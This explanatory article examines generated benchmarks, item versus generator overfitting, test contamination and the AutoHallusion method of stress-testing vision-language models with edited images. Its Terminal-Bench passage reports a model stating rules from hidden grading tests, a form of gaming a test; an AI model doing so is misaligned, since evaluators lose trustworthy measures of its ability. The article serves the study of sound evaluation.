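# Automatically generated benchmarks for AI models, and whether they avoid overfitting

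## What a generated benchmark is and what it means to overfit one

A benchmark is a set of test items and a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. Usually people write or collect the items, publish them as a fixed list and run every model on that list. A generated benchmark replaces the list with a generator, which can be a program, a set of templates or a language model, that produces as many test items as the evaluator wants. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found newly hand-written items in 43.3% of them and items from a language model in 31.2%. Most of the benchmarks mixed several sources.

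### Why people write difficult items by hand

Bean and colleagues treat a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand in for a phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the reference answer. The items are a sample from a much larger set of possible questions, so a score supports a claim about reasoning only if the sample represents that set. For example, mathematics examinations such as the AIME forbid calculators, so their setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, and a high score predicts little about performance on problems with large numbers.

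Ordinary examples can also make a model look better than it is. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) reviews 257 papers on how to evaluate language systems. Researchers in that literature complain that scores tend to be too optimistic when test items are drawn at random from the same data as the training set, and that models use shortcuts. In tests of whether one sentence follows from another, some models could often guess the label from cues in the second sentence alone. Researchers respond with hand-crafted corner cases, which are unusual items likely to make a model fail.

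*HallusionBench*, by Guan, Liu and colleagues, is a benchmark of this sort for vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. It tests for hallucination, meaning answers that contain information absent from the image. Human experts collected 346 images, 165 original and 181 edited by hand, and wrote 1,129 yes/no questions about them. The set contains 455 control pairs, in which the same question comes with an original and an edited image, or with and without an image. One question asks whether the three angles in a drawing of a triangle add up to 180 degrees. GPT-4V, OpenAI's vision-language model of 2023, answered yes and cited the theorem. When the experts edited the drawing so that the right answer became no, GPT-4V repeated its answer and its explanation.

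Guan and colleagues counted a question as solved only if the model answered it correctly for every version of the image. GPT-4V solved 31.42% when people graded its answers and 28.79% when GPT-4 graded them. With GPT-4 as grader, Claude 3 solved 21.76% and random guessing 15.60%. Claude 3's score contradicts the abstract's claim that every model except GPT-4V scored below 16%. On the edited images, 38.37% of GPT-4V's individual answers were correct, no better than the 39.06% for random guessing.

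The grading in HallusionBench was largely automatic, although people wrote every item. The word "automated" often refers only to grading, not to generating the items. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses "automated benchmark evaluations" in this sense in a draft guide on choosing, running and reporting benchmarks, which it announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026).

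HallusionBench's scores are out of date, but newer models still struggle with similar images. In *CDH-Bench* (2026), GPT-5.4 answered 63.67% of yes/no questions correctly on images that contradict common sense and 93.33% on their ordinary counterparts. Gemini 3.1 Pro preview did slightly better on the odd images (90.33% against 87.67%), but about seven points worse on them when the questions were multiple-choice. Scores also varied widely between models on *Seeing Is Believing?* (2026), a test of visual illusions and anomalies, where Gemini 3 Pro averaged 69.23 and GPT-5-chat-latest 35.23. The difficulty evidently extends beyond the images that one group of experts chose. It is harder to tell how often it matters in ordinary use, because all these tests use images that someone selected or made for their oddity.

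In *AutoHallusion*, Wu, Guan and colleagues (2024) made the most direct objection to hand-crafted items. They considered it unclear whether such examples are rare corner cases or signs of a general failure, and warned that fine-tuning a model on a small benchmark (training it further on those items) may only overfit the benchmark. Several of them had also worked on HallusionBench, and had ended that earlier paper with the hope that its benchmark would help others fine-tune their models.

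### Ways to generate items

The proposed remedy is to write down a strategy for making items and let a machine carry it out. Five methods are common:

- A template is a sentence or problem with blanks, which a program fills with different names, numbers or words.
- A program can assemble a problem from random parts, such as a graph or a database table, and compute the correct answer itself.
- Image editing adds an object to a picture or removes one, and the right answer follows from the edit.
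- A search procedure tries many inputs on a model and keeps those that cause errors, an approach that software engineers call fuzzing and that *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies to models as recent as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.
- A language model can write new questions from a description or rewrite the questions of an older benchmark.

Developers often combine these methods, and can produce far more data than experts could by hand. *A Survey of State of the Art Large Vision Language Models* (2025) lists Hal-Eval, a hallucination test whose makers used GPT-4 to help construct two million image-caption pairs.

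### Three claims that can fail separately

People who recommend generated benchmarks usually make three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that the items reveal general failure patterns, that a model cannot memorise them, and that they still measure the intended ability.

A failure pattern is a describable class of inputs on which a model errs repeatedly. A large number of items is not enough to establish one. A program could produce ten thousand variants of the edited triangle, and they might all reflect one oddity in one model. The risk is greatest when a generator searches for the errors of a particular model, because it may keep exactly the items that only that model gets wrong. The natural check is the transfer rate, the share of the items one model gets wrong that another model also gets wrong. Changing the setting, for example from synthetic pictures to photographs, also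 helps.

The claim about memorisation responds to contamination, the presence of test items or close copies of them in a model's training data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Large Language Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination*, distinguish exact copies from copies with small changes of wording or punctuation. They also propose a measure of how well a generator avoids repeating itself. Their collision rate is the average overlap between two independent runs:

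collision rate = average of (items that both runs contain ÷ items in the benchmark)

Suppose a template has one blank for a name, with 20 names to choose from, and two blanks for numbers between 1 and 50. It can produce 20 × 50 × 50 = 50,000 different problems. Two random draws of 500 problems would share about five, a collision rate of 1%, so a model that had memorized one draw word for word would gain almost nothing on the next. But the same method solves all 50,000 problems, and a model could learn it without getting better at any other kind of problem. Chen and colleagues ask whether a public generator can still reflect a model's true capabilities once developers train on its output, which cannot be determined from a low collision rate.

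Psychologists use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score supports a claim about the ability it is supposed to measure. A generator can reduce a benchmark's construct validity in several ways. The reference answers may be wrong or ambiguous, a defect known as label noise. Chen and colleagues report that human annotators found problems of faithfulness or answerability in about 10% of the items of LatestEval, a reading test whose questions are written by a language model. New versions of items may also be harder than the originals, in which case a lower score on the new versions is not evidence that a model memorised the originals.

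A benchmark with flawless items can still measure the wrong thing. A program that generates multiplication problems from random eight-digit numbers would almost never repeat a problem and would always have the right answer, but few people would accept scores on those problems as a measure of mathematical reasoning. Yet according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as though they were the capability itself.

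### Two kinds of overfitting

In machine learning, a model overfits when it fits its training examples better than it fits new cases. With a generated benchmark there are two sorts of new case to consider. Fresh items are items that come from the same generator, or that people write to the same recipe, after the model's training. An independent test covers the same ability but comes from a different method, so that it shares no generator with the benchmark. The items already published are the released items. Two definitions follow:

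item overfitting = accuracy on released items − accuracy on fresh items

generator overfitting = gain on fresh items after training − gain on an independent test after training

In a hypothetical example, a model initially scores 60% on the released items, 60% on fresh items and 58% on an independent test. Its developers then train one copy on the released items and another on a large amount of new output from the generator.

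| | Released items | Fresh items | Independent test | Item overfitting | Generator overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 60 | 58 | 0 | – |
| After training on the released items | 92 | 64 | 59 | 28 | 3 |
| After training on the generator's output | 95 | 94 | 63 | 1 | 29 |

Training on the released items raises the published score by 32 points but the score on fresh items by only 4. The difference, 92 − 64 = 28 points, is item overfitting, which anyone can detect by testing on fresh items. Training on the generator's output leaves a gap of only 95 − 94 = 1 point between the two scores, so an evaluator who checked nothing else would conclude that the ability had risen from 60% to 94%. On the independent test, however, the model gains only 5 points, compared with 34 on fresh items. The difference, 34 − 5 = 29 points, is generator overfitting, which testing on fresh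 items does not reveal.

NIST's announcement of a statistical guide for evaluators, *New Report* (2026), draws a related distinction between benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, and generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. If a model scores much better on released items than on fresh ones, its benchmark accuracy is a poor guide to its generalized accuracy. But if "similar" means "from the same generator", the 94% in the example is a correct generalized accuracy, and only a test with questions from outside that generator would show how little the model has improved at anything else.

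The usual precautions mostly guard against item overfitting. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) checked all 1,535 of its training tasks against 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. Such a search is good at finding copies and close paraphrases, but it may miss a new problem made by the same method as a test item. NIST's programme for testing models on blind data, which will begin with vision-language models, keeps the test data away from models in advance (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*). Secrecy protects individual items, but it offers less protection if developers can imitate the method that produced them.

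A model can benefit from practice on a test's format without having seen the test items. *Task Contamination* (2023) searched the training data of Alpaca and Vicuna, two fine-tuned versions of Meta's LLaMA, for examples of the tasks being tested. Both models did better than LLaMA on tasks with more than one such example. This resembles generator overfitting, but the comparison lacks the independent test that the definition requires, so the improvement could be a real gain in ability. Overfitting can also arise without training on similar items. Bean and colleagues point out that when many researchers work to raise the same score, they gradually select techniques that suit that one benchmark.

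Both quantities need careful interpretation. If each score in the invented example came from a separate draw of 500 items, a score near 60% would have a standard error of about two points. The 3 points of generator overfitting after training on the released items are calculated from four such scores, so they could easily be due to chance. Evaluators often ignore this uncertainty, and only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and colleagues came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. The two gains may also be on different scales. If the independent test is much harder, a 5-point rise on it might represent more progress than it seems to.

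How much generator overfitting matters depends on what someone wants to conclude from the score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter on measurement in AI, treats validity as a property of how scores are interpreted, and on that view the same 94% can be sound for one purpose and misleading for another. A company that needs a model to solve exactly the problems the generator produces can rely on the 94%. A researcher who wants to know whether the model reasons better should give more weight to the rise from 58% to 63%.

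## How far fixed benchmarks have been overfitted

People who favour generated benchmarks assume that a fixed list of test items loses its value once developers train on it. Researchers can measure this effect, called item overfitting, by writing new items in the same way as the old ones and comparing scores on the two sets. They found little sign of it in the image classifiers of the 2010s and a moderate amount in some language models of 2024. Evidence from 2026 suggests a large amount in at least one model.

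### New photographs for old benchmarks

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are collections of labelled photographs. For almost ten years researchers compared image classifiers on the same test photographs, and many tuned their models' settings directly on them. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt both test sets to see whether this had inflated the scores. They collected new photographs from the original sources and gave the labellers the original instructions. The new sets contained 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

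All the classifiers did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the ranking hardly changed, and on CIFAR-10 the old and new scores lay close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7

By this formula, a model with 90% on the original images would score about 79.4% on the new ones, and a model with 95% would score about 87.9%, so a five-point gain on the original images corresponds to a gain of about 8.5 points on the new ones. If developers had raised their scores mainly by fitting the original images, the gain on the new images would have been less than five points. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues had already found smaller drops in accuracy for newer models.

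Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder than the originals. They had at least ten crowd workers judge whether each candidate photograph for ImageNet showed a given object, then built three correctly labelled test sets that differed in the share of workers who had selected each image. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when 73% of workers had selected the images, 3.2 points lower at 85%, and 2.1 points higher at 93%.

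The 11.8-point drop came from the set that was meant to match ImageNet's selection rates. But those rates are noisy estimates, and matching on them can leave one set harder than the other. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, measured the rates again and corrected for this bias, which left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. Item overfitting could still account for some of that remainder, because Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form that lowers every model's score on new images by the same amount.

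### Why web text changes the situation

The developers of these classifiers used the test images to choose between models, so they learned little from the images beyond an overall score. The web text used to train a language model may contain the test questions and answers themselves. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) describes an experiment by Magar and Schwartz that separates memorization, in which the model stores the leaked examples, from exploitation, in which it uses them to score higher. The paper reports that exploitation grew with model size and with the number of times each example was repeated.

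Seeing a benchmark answer once, long before training ends, may have little effect on a model's score. In *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), researchers inserted the answers to questions from seven benchmarks into a model's training text. Scores rose more when the answers were repeated more often, but the gain faded as training continued. For answers repeated 144 times, it was still detectable after the model had trained on five times as much text as is usually recommended for its size.

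Leaking benchmark questions late in training can raise scores a lot. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compared three ways of fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model. The model averaged 42.47% on six benchmarks after training on 15,000 clean examples, and 53.27% after training on 13,735 examples that included three copies of each benchmark. Training on 1.2 million clean examples raised the average to 61.18%. The leaked tests therefore produced more than half of that improvement with about 1% of the data.

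### A new test to match GSM8K

In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) applied the method of Recht and colleagues to language models. They commissioned GSM1k, 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark that OpenAI released in 2021. They considered generating problems by inserting new numbers into templates, as GSM-Symbolic later did, but objected that templates cover only a tiny part of the possible problems.

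Human annotators therefore wrote every problem without help from a language model. Each saw three GSM8K problems and had to write new ones that took a specified number of steps to solve. Other annotators then solved the problems without seeing the intended answers, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 initial problems, 1,375 passed all the checks. The researchers then removed another 170 so that the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

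They also tested whether the match was good enough:

- Nineteen people looked at sets of five problems and tried to find the one from GSM1k. They succeeded 21.83% of the time, against 20% by chance.
- Fourteen people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 on GSM8K and 4.36 on GSM1k, so the new test may be slightly easier.
- Two older models, which had no access to GSM8K, scored about the same on both. This is weak evidence, since the largest version of GPT-2 solved fewer than 1% of the problems on either test.

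The latest version of the paper gives the largest drop as 8 points, but other authors still repeat the figure of 13 from the first version.

| Model | GSM8K (%) | GSM1k (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
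| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |

Microsoft's Phi models and most of the Mistral models did better on GSM8K than on the new problems at almost every size. The leading models of the time, including the GPT-4, Claude and Gemini families, showed little or no drop. Of the 63 models in the paper's main table, 17 dropped by more than chance would readily explain (a z-score above 1.96). Even those models had learned some arithmetic. Phi-2, for example, lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems.

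Memorisation explains part of the pattern. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K tended to have larger drops, but the relation was loose. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops although it assigned the text a fairly low probability. The Llemma models had almost no drop although their training data contained a few GSM8K problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some developers trained on problems similar to those in GSM8K or chose the version of their model that scored best on it.

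The small gap between the leading models' scores on GSM8K and GSM1k is good evidence against overfitting to specific questions. But GSM1k was built the same way as GSM8K, so it cannot show whether the models' skill extends to other kinds of mathematics problems.

### Models that recite the test

By November 2026 some developers had released models that could write out large parts of well-known tests. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, examined four public base models, which have been trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They used 20 benchmarks of common sense, reasoning, programming, mathematics and science. Two of the programming benchmarks reuse questions from two others, so the 20 are not fully independent.

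Evaluators usually show a base model a few solved examples and a new question, then stop it after it answers. Qin and colleagues let the models keep writing and searched the output for other questions from the same test set, excluding any that had appeared in the input. They counted a question as leaked only if the model reproduced it in full, including any answer options or accompanying text, along with the reference answer. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the model had to reproduce the benchmark's own solution, and a different working program did not count.

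Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base solved one HumanEval problem and then wrote out the next four in order, with their solutions. It also copied the benchmark's misspelling "examble". This is hard to explain unless the test was in the training data.

Qin and colleagues then calculated an "Anti-Hack score" by marking every leaked item as wrong and keeping the total number of items unchanged.

| Base model | HumanEval leaked (%) | GSM8K leaked (%) | Average score | Anti-Hack average |
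|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3 | 80.1 | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8 | 4.4 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7 | 5.1 | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1 | 0.8 | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE drops from first place to last on the Anti-Hack score. But that score is a lower limit rather than an estimate of ability, because it gives no credit for leaked problems, and a model might have solved many of them without having seen them. ERNIE's GSM8K score falls from 91.21% to 17.21% mainly because only about 20% of the items can still earn credit. The published figures imply that it solved about 86.5% of those items and about 92% of the leaked ones.

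The same calculation gives a more worrying result for GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions. ERNIE answered about 76% of the leaked questions correctly and 50% of the others. The other three models, for which Qin and colleagues found no leaked GPQA questions, scored between 47.54% and 50.89% on the full set. ERNIE's lead of more than 8 points therefore seems to come from the leaked questions. The comparison is rough, since the two groups of questions may differ in difficulty and the search may have missed some leaks.

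The search can also overcount leaked items. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model that sees one sentence can often write the other. All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of it, and Qin and colleagues do not treat this as evidence of a leak. They still subtract those items in the Anti-Hack average, and this subtraction accounts for about a third of the small drops in the scores of DeepSeek and Hy3. Conversely, a model that reproduces none of a test may still have trained on it.

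Qin and colleagues call this kind of contamination benchleaking. They use "benchmaxxing" for training aimed at a benchmark without the test items themselves, for instance on similar problems. They found signs of both in models that had received further training as assistants and agents:

- On 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code, Kimi-K3.1-Pro scored 68.0%, compared with 83.8% on the original versions. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The changes may also have made some tasks harder.
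- On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated rules from the hidden grading tests in 9 of 63 tasks. Its predecessor Kimi-K3 did so in one. In a music task it listed the four vocal ranges that the grader checked, although the instructions gave none. An automatic judge counted these cases, so they are less certain than the word-for-word matches in the base models.

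### When a score on seen items is still informative

If a model memorised every item on a test and guessed at everything else, its test answers would be identical to those of a model that always answers correctly. In *Toward a Theory of Evaluability*, Talwar (2026) examines when an evaluator can still estimate accuracy from items the model may have seen, without assuming anything about the model or its training.

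The answer depends on how often the same inputs recur in use. Talwar proves that accurate estimates are possible only if a small number of inputs account for nearly all of the use. He calls such a distribution of inputs amenable and describes it by a sequence of numbers:

aₜ = an upper limit on the share of use that falls outside some set of t inputs

Suppose the second most common question is a quarter as frequent as the first, the third a ninth as frequent, and so on. The 100 most common questions then make up at least 99% of use. A transit company's chatbot may come close to this. Many passengers will ask the price of a monthly pass. Even if that question was in the training data, the company needs to know whether the chatbot answers it correctly.

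Most reasoning tests are different, because they are meant to predict performance on problems the model has not seen. This applies even to a template with 50,000 equally likely problems, since a model's perfect answers to 500 of them are little evidence of how it would do on the rest.

Evaluators can do better if they can also ask the model new questions, even without knowing the answers. For some kinds of function, they can check the model's answers against each other. If the correct function f is linear, for example, then f(x) must equal f(x + r) − f(r) for any r. A model that has memorised only f(x) is likely to fail this check. Few benchmark questions have this kind of structure, although Talwar sees some resemblance in tests that shuffle multiple-choice options.

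Talwar distinguishes evaluation, which estimates a model's accuracy, from benchmarking, which compares models. The image classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on new photographs, so the old test sets remained useful for comparison even though the absolute scores did not carry over. This depends on all the models having a similar advantage on the old test sets. ERNIE's result on GPQA suggests that the ranking can also be distorted when test questions leak to some models more than others.

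### Remedies that need no generator

The simplest remedy is to keep the test private, as Zhang and colleagues did with GSM1k. They paid annotators about $180,000 for writing, checking and comparison experiments, or roughly $150 per finished problem. To test commercial models, they had to send the questions to the companies that ran them, so they held back extra problems in case of a leak. They also promised to publish the set by June 2025, or earlier if three independently trained open models reached 95%. Until a private test is published, outsiders cannot check its questions for mistakes, and developers must rely on its holder to score their models.

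Another option is to ask about events that took place after a model's training data ended. AntiLeakBench automates this by building questions from recently updated facts. This works only until the questions enter the next model's training data, so someone must keep replacing them. Scores from January and June then come from different tests, which makes it hard to measure progress.

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), a position paper at the ICML machine-learning conference, proposes publishing tests in a form that models can answer but not learn from. The answers would be in plain text, but each question would be published as the numbers a model computes from it. Nearly all current language models are Transformers, which convert each piece of text into numbers called keys and values. A Transformer can answer a question from these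 stored numbers and one further set of numbers for the last piece of the question, but standard training requires the text itself.

The files would be large. The stored numbers for 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) take up about 50 GB for Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. Al-Lawati and colleagues think compression could reduce this to 350 MB, and on their conference poster they estimate 3.7 GB for MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge. But 350 MB is only 0.7% of the original data. If evaluators kept 12%, the share at which earlier work found that performance held up, they would need 6 GB for the same 100,000 tokens.

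The method also might not work. Each model has its own internal numbers, so evaluators would have to translate the files from one model to another. The paper relies on related research and does not test the method on an actual benchmark. Attackers have recovered the original text from stored numbers in some older designs, though with less success in newer ones. A user might also ask the model to repeat the question it received. Readers could not check the questions for errors, and the method is poorly suited to long conversations and to tasks in which a model's actions change what it sees next, such as those in Terminal-Bench, where Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated the hidden rules.

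## AutoHallusion: generating images that contradict a model's expectations

AutoHallusion is a program that tests vision-language models with pictures edited to contradict what a model would expect to see. Wu and colleagues, who developed it, objected to hand-written hallucination tests because models may overfit to them, because they take a lot of labour, and because a collection of odd examples gives developers little insight unless someone understands what causes the errors. They claimed that automatic generation "overcomes the fragility of hand-crafted benchmarks".

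Wu and colleagues suspected that vision-language models hallucinate because they rely too much on language. A vision-language model contains a language model, which has learned that some things usually occur together, such as a monitor, a keyboard and a mouse. If the association is strong, the model may report a mouse that is not in the picture. Psychologists call such a pattern, learned from past experience, a schema. Wu and colleagues borrowed two ways of violating a schema: adding something that does not belong, such as an octopus in front of the monitor, or leaving out something that would normally be there.

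### The search for a misleading picture

Wu and colleagues state the task as an optimisation problem over an image I, a set of objects Q to ask about, and a set of objects C that serves as context:

maximise d[f_LVLM(I, T(Q)), y_Q]

subject to d[f_LVLM(I, T(Q)), f_LLM(T(C), T(Q))] ≤ ε, with C ⊂ V and Q ∩ C = ∅

The symbols have the following meanings:

- V is the set of everything in the image, including objects, their attributes and the relations between them.
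- T turns a set of objects into text, either a description or a question.
- f_LVLM is the answer of the whole model, which sees the image. f_LLM is the answer of its language component, which gets only a written description of the context.
- y_Q is the right answer.
- d is a distance, small when two texts agree and large when they conflict, and ε is a small tolerance.

The program searches for a picture and a question for which the model's answer is as wrong as possible while staying close to the answer it would give without the picture. The second condition is meant to separate errors caused by language from errors in perceiving the picture. The objects in the question must not appear in the context, because a language model given the text "there is a sheep in the office" is unlikely to answer that there isn't one.

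Nobody can search all possible images, so the program asks the model text-only questions to find objects that are very unlikely in a given context (a probability of at most δ) or very likely (at least 1 − δ). It then makes an image that contradicts the model's expectation. It does not check whether the model's wrong answer matched the text-only answer, so an error counts as a success for the program even if the model just failed to recognise a small object.

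### From a scene to a question

The program starts with the name of a scene, such as "messy office workspace". The model under test adds details, and OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 3 draws the scene. The program can also start from a real photograph. An object detector then lists what is in the picture.

Next the program chooses an object q* by one of three rules, in which c stands for each thing already in the scene:

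abnormal object insertion: q* = argmax over q of Σ_c d(f_LLM(T(c), T(q)), y_q)

paired object insertion: q* = argmin over q of min_c d(f_LLM(T(c), T(q)), y_q)

correlated object removal: q* = argmin over q of Σ_c d(f_LLM(T(c), T(q)), y_q)

Argmax picks the candidate with the largest value, and argmin picks the one with the smallest. Suppose an office contains a desk, a printer and a chair, and let the distance be one minus the probability that the language component assigns to a candidate given one of these objects. The numbers below are invented.

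| Candidate | Given desk | Given printer | Given chair | Sum | Smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sheep | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.97 | 0.99 |
| Toner cartridge | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.05 |
| Keyboard | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

The abnormal strategy selects the sheep, which has the largest sum, and pastes it into the office. The paired strategy selects the toner cartridge because it is closely tied to a single object, the printer. It inserts the printer without the cartridge, and the question is about the cartridge. The removal strategy selects the keyboard, which fits the whole scene best, and erases it.

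On their project page, Wu and colleagues show real output from each strategy:

- **Abnormal insertion:** the program pasted a sheep into a cluttered office. GPT-4V first confirmed that there was a sheep. When the question came with a caption that mentioned a brown goat, it said there was no sheep, only a goat.
- **Paired insertion:** the program added a person to a night-time street with a bus and asked about a smartphone. GPT-4V saw none. When the question mentioned the person, it answered that the person seemed to be holding one.
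- **Correlated removal:** the program replaced the bar stools in a kitchen with two white towels. GPT-4V reported two stools with white towels hanging on them.

The questions are about whether an object is present or where it is relative to another object. The program has the position of each object it pasted, so it can check an answer such as "left of the mirror". It asks each question several times with different amounts of accompanying text, from none to a full caption written by the tested model. A mistake in that caption may lead the model to answer incorrectly.

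### Three success rates

GPT-4V-Turbo, one of the five tested models, also served as the judge. Wu and colleagues describe the tests as attacks, so a high success rate means that the model did badly. They report three rates:

- The manipulation attack success rate compares the model's answers with the intended right answer. It can be wrong if the editing failed.
- The conflict attack success rate looks for contradictions between a model's answers about the same image, or between an answer and the model's own caption. It does not depend on the intended answer, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be false.
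- The overall attack success rate combines the two.

They generated 200 synthetic cases for each experiment and used 126 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday scenes with labelled objects. About 5,000 cut-outs from COCO photographs supplied objects to paste into the real scenes. The overall success rates, in percent, were:

| Model | Abnormal, synthetic | Paired, synthetic | Removal, synthetic | Abnormal, real | Paired, real | Removal, real |
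|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V-Turbo | 96.0 | 99.5 | 93.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 94.4 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.0 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.8 |
| Claude 3 | 97.4 | 100.0 | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 98.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.7 | 93.1 |
| miniGPT4 | 98.1 | 100.0 | 96.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.8 |

The paper's headline figures, 97.7% for synthetic images and 98.7% for real ones, are each the average of the 15 cells on that side. Wu and colleagues suggest that real photographs caused more errors because they are more complex and varied. The cut-outs may also have been harder to recognise than objects drawn for the purpose.

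A few of the numbers cannot be quite right. LLaVA-1.5's overall rate for removal from real images is 93.1%, which is lower than the 97.6% manipulation rate it should include. The model's 99.7% for paired insertion cannot come from a single run on 126 scenes, because one exception would lower the rate to 99.2%.

### Why nearly every case counts as a success

AutoHallusion evidently counts a case as a success if the model fails on any of several questions, so a success rate of 97.7% does not mean that the models gave wrong answers 97.7% of the time. With abnormal insertion, for example, GPT-4V-Turbo's overall rate was 96.0%, higher than both its manipulation rate (80.0%) and its conflict rate (92.5%).

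This makes a large difference. Wu and colleagues also assembled a curated benchmark from the program's output, on which GPT-4V-Turbo scored 66.0%, so it was wrong 34% of the time. If errors were independent, the share of cases with at least one error would be:

1 − 0.66ⁿ, where n is the number of questions per case

That gives 71% for three questions, 87% for five and 96% for eight. Eight is only an illustration, since the paper does not report the number of questions per case. The calculation also assumes that errors about the same picture are independent, which is unlikely. But it shows that an ordinary error rate can produce the headline figure. A model that was wrong 10% of the time would still fail 57% of eight-question cases.

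The judge also made mistakes. Wu and colleagues checked successful cases by hand and found that it had evaluated 92.6% of them correctly. If that share applies to whole cases, about 90.5% of the synthetic cases were genuine successes (97.7 × 0.926). The check did not cover the few cases in which the judge found no error.

Several published examples show how a reasonable answer could count as a hallucination. The program pasted a microwave into a photograph of children with goats, and GPT-4V answered that the original scene had no microwave and that the one in the picture looked edited in. The judge marked this as wrong. In a picture of a dessert table, the program removed one glass but missed another. GPT-4V correctly reported the second glass, and the judge marked that wrong too. In the office example, GPT-4V's two answers both described the pasted animal and differed only on whether it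 was a sheep or a goat.

### Random objects work almost as well

If violated expectations caused most of the errors, a carefully chosen abnormal object should cause more errors than a random one. Wu and colleagues tested this on GPT-4V-Turbo by inserting abnormal objects, random objects, and objects that matched the scene.

| Inserted object | Overall success (%) | Existence, wrong answer (%) | Existence, conflict (%) | Spatial relation, wrong answer (%) |
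|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 96.0 | 62.0 | 88.5 | 71.2 |
| Random | 98.5 | 50.5 | 89.0 | 74.9 |
| Matching | 93.0 | 27.5 | 85.5 | 70.9 |

The overall rate was slightly higher for random objects than for abnormal ones, but with 200 cases each, the difference could easily be due to chance. The rate was 93.0% even for objects that belonged in the scene. Conflicting answers and position errors were also about equally common whatever the program inserted. GPT-4V-Turbo was evidently bad at judging where pasted objects were, and it often changed its answer when the accompanying text changed. Neither weakness has much to do with whether the object fits the scene.

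On questions about whether an object is in the image, GPT-4V-Turbo gave at least one wrong answer in 62.0% of cases with abnormal objects and 27.5% of cases with matching ones. The 34.5-point gap is strong evidence that expectations set by the context affect the model's answers. The gap between abnormal and random objects is only 11.5 points, a little over two standard errors, perhaps because a random object is usually out of place too.

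The results depended on the inserted object's size as well as its strangeness. The object normally measured 200 × 200 pixels in a 1024 × 1024 image, less than 4% of the area. When Wu and colleagues varied the size with abnormal insertion, GPT-4V-Turbo's rate of wrong answers about existence fell from 78.5% at 100 × 100 pixels to 43.5% at 400 × 400. They attributed this to the difficulty that the image-processing part of the model has with small objects, and said that such errors are visual illusions rather than the hallucinations they wanted to study. They chose 200 × 200 as a compromise, so their main results include both kinds of error.

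### Images that a model proposed itself

In the main experiment, each model filled in the scene and proposed the objects for its own test. Wu and colleagues also tested all five models on one common set of synthetic images, made with GPT-4V-Turbo's proposals. The table shows the share of abnormal-insertion cases in which the model answered wrongly about whether an object was in the image.

| Model | Images from its own proposals (%) | Images from GPT-4V-Turbo's proposals (%) |
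|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V-Turbo | 62.0 | 62.0 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 75.5 | 66.5 |
| Claude 3 | 81.5 | 82.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.4 | 70.5 |
| miniGPT4 | 89.8 | 61.8 |

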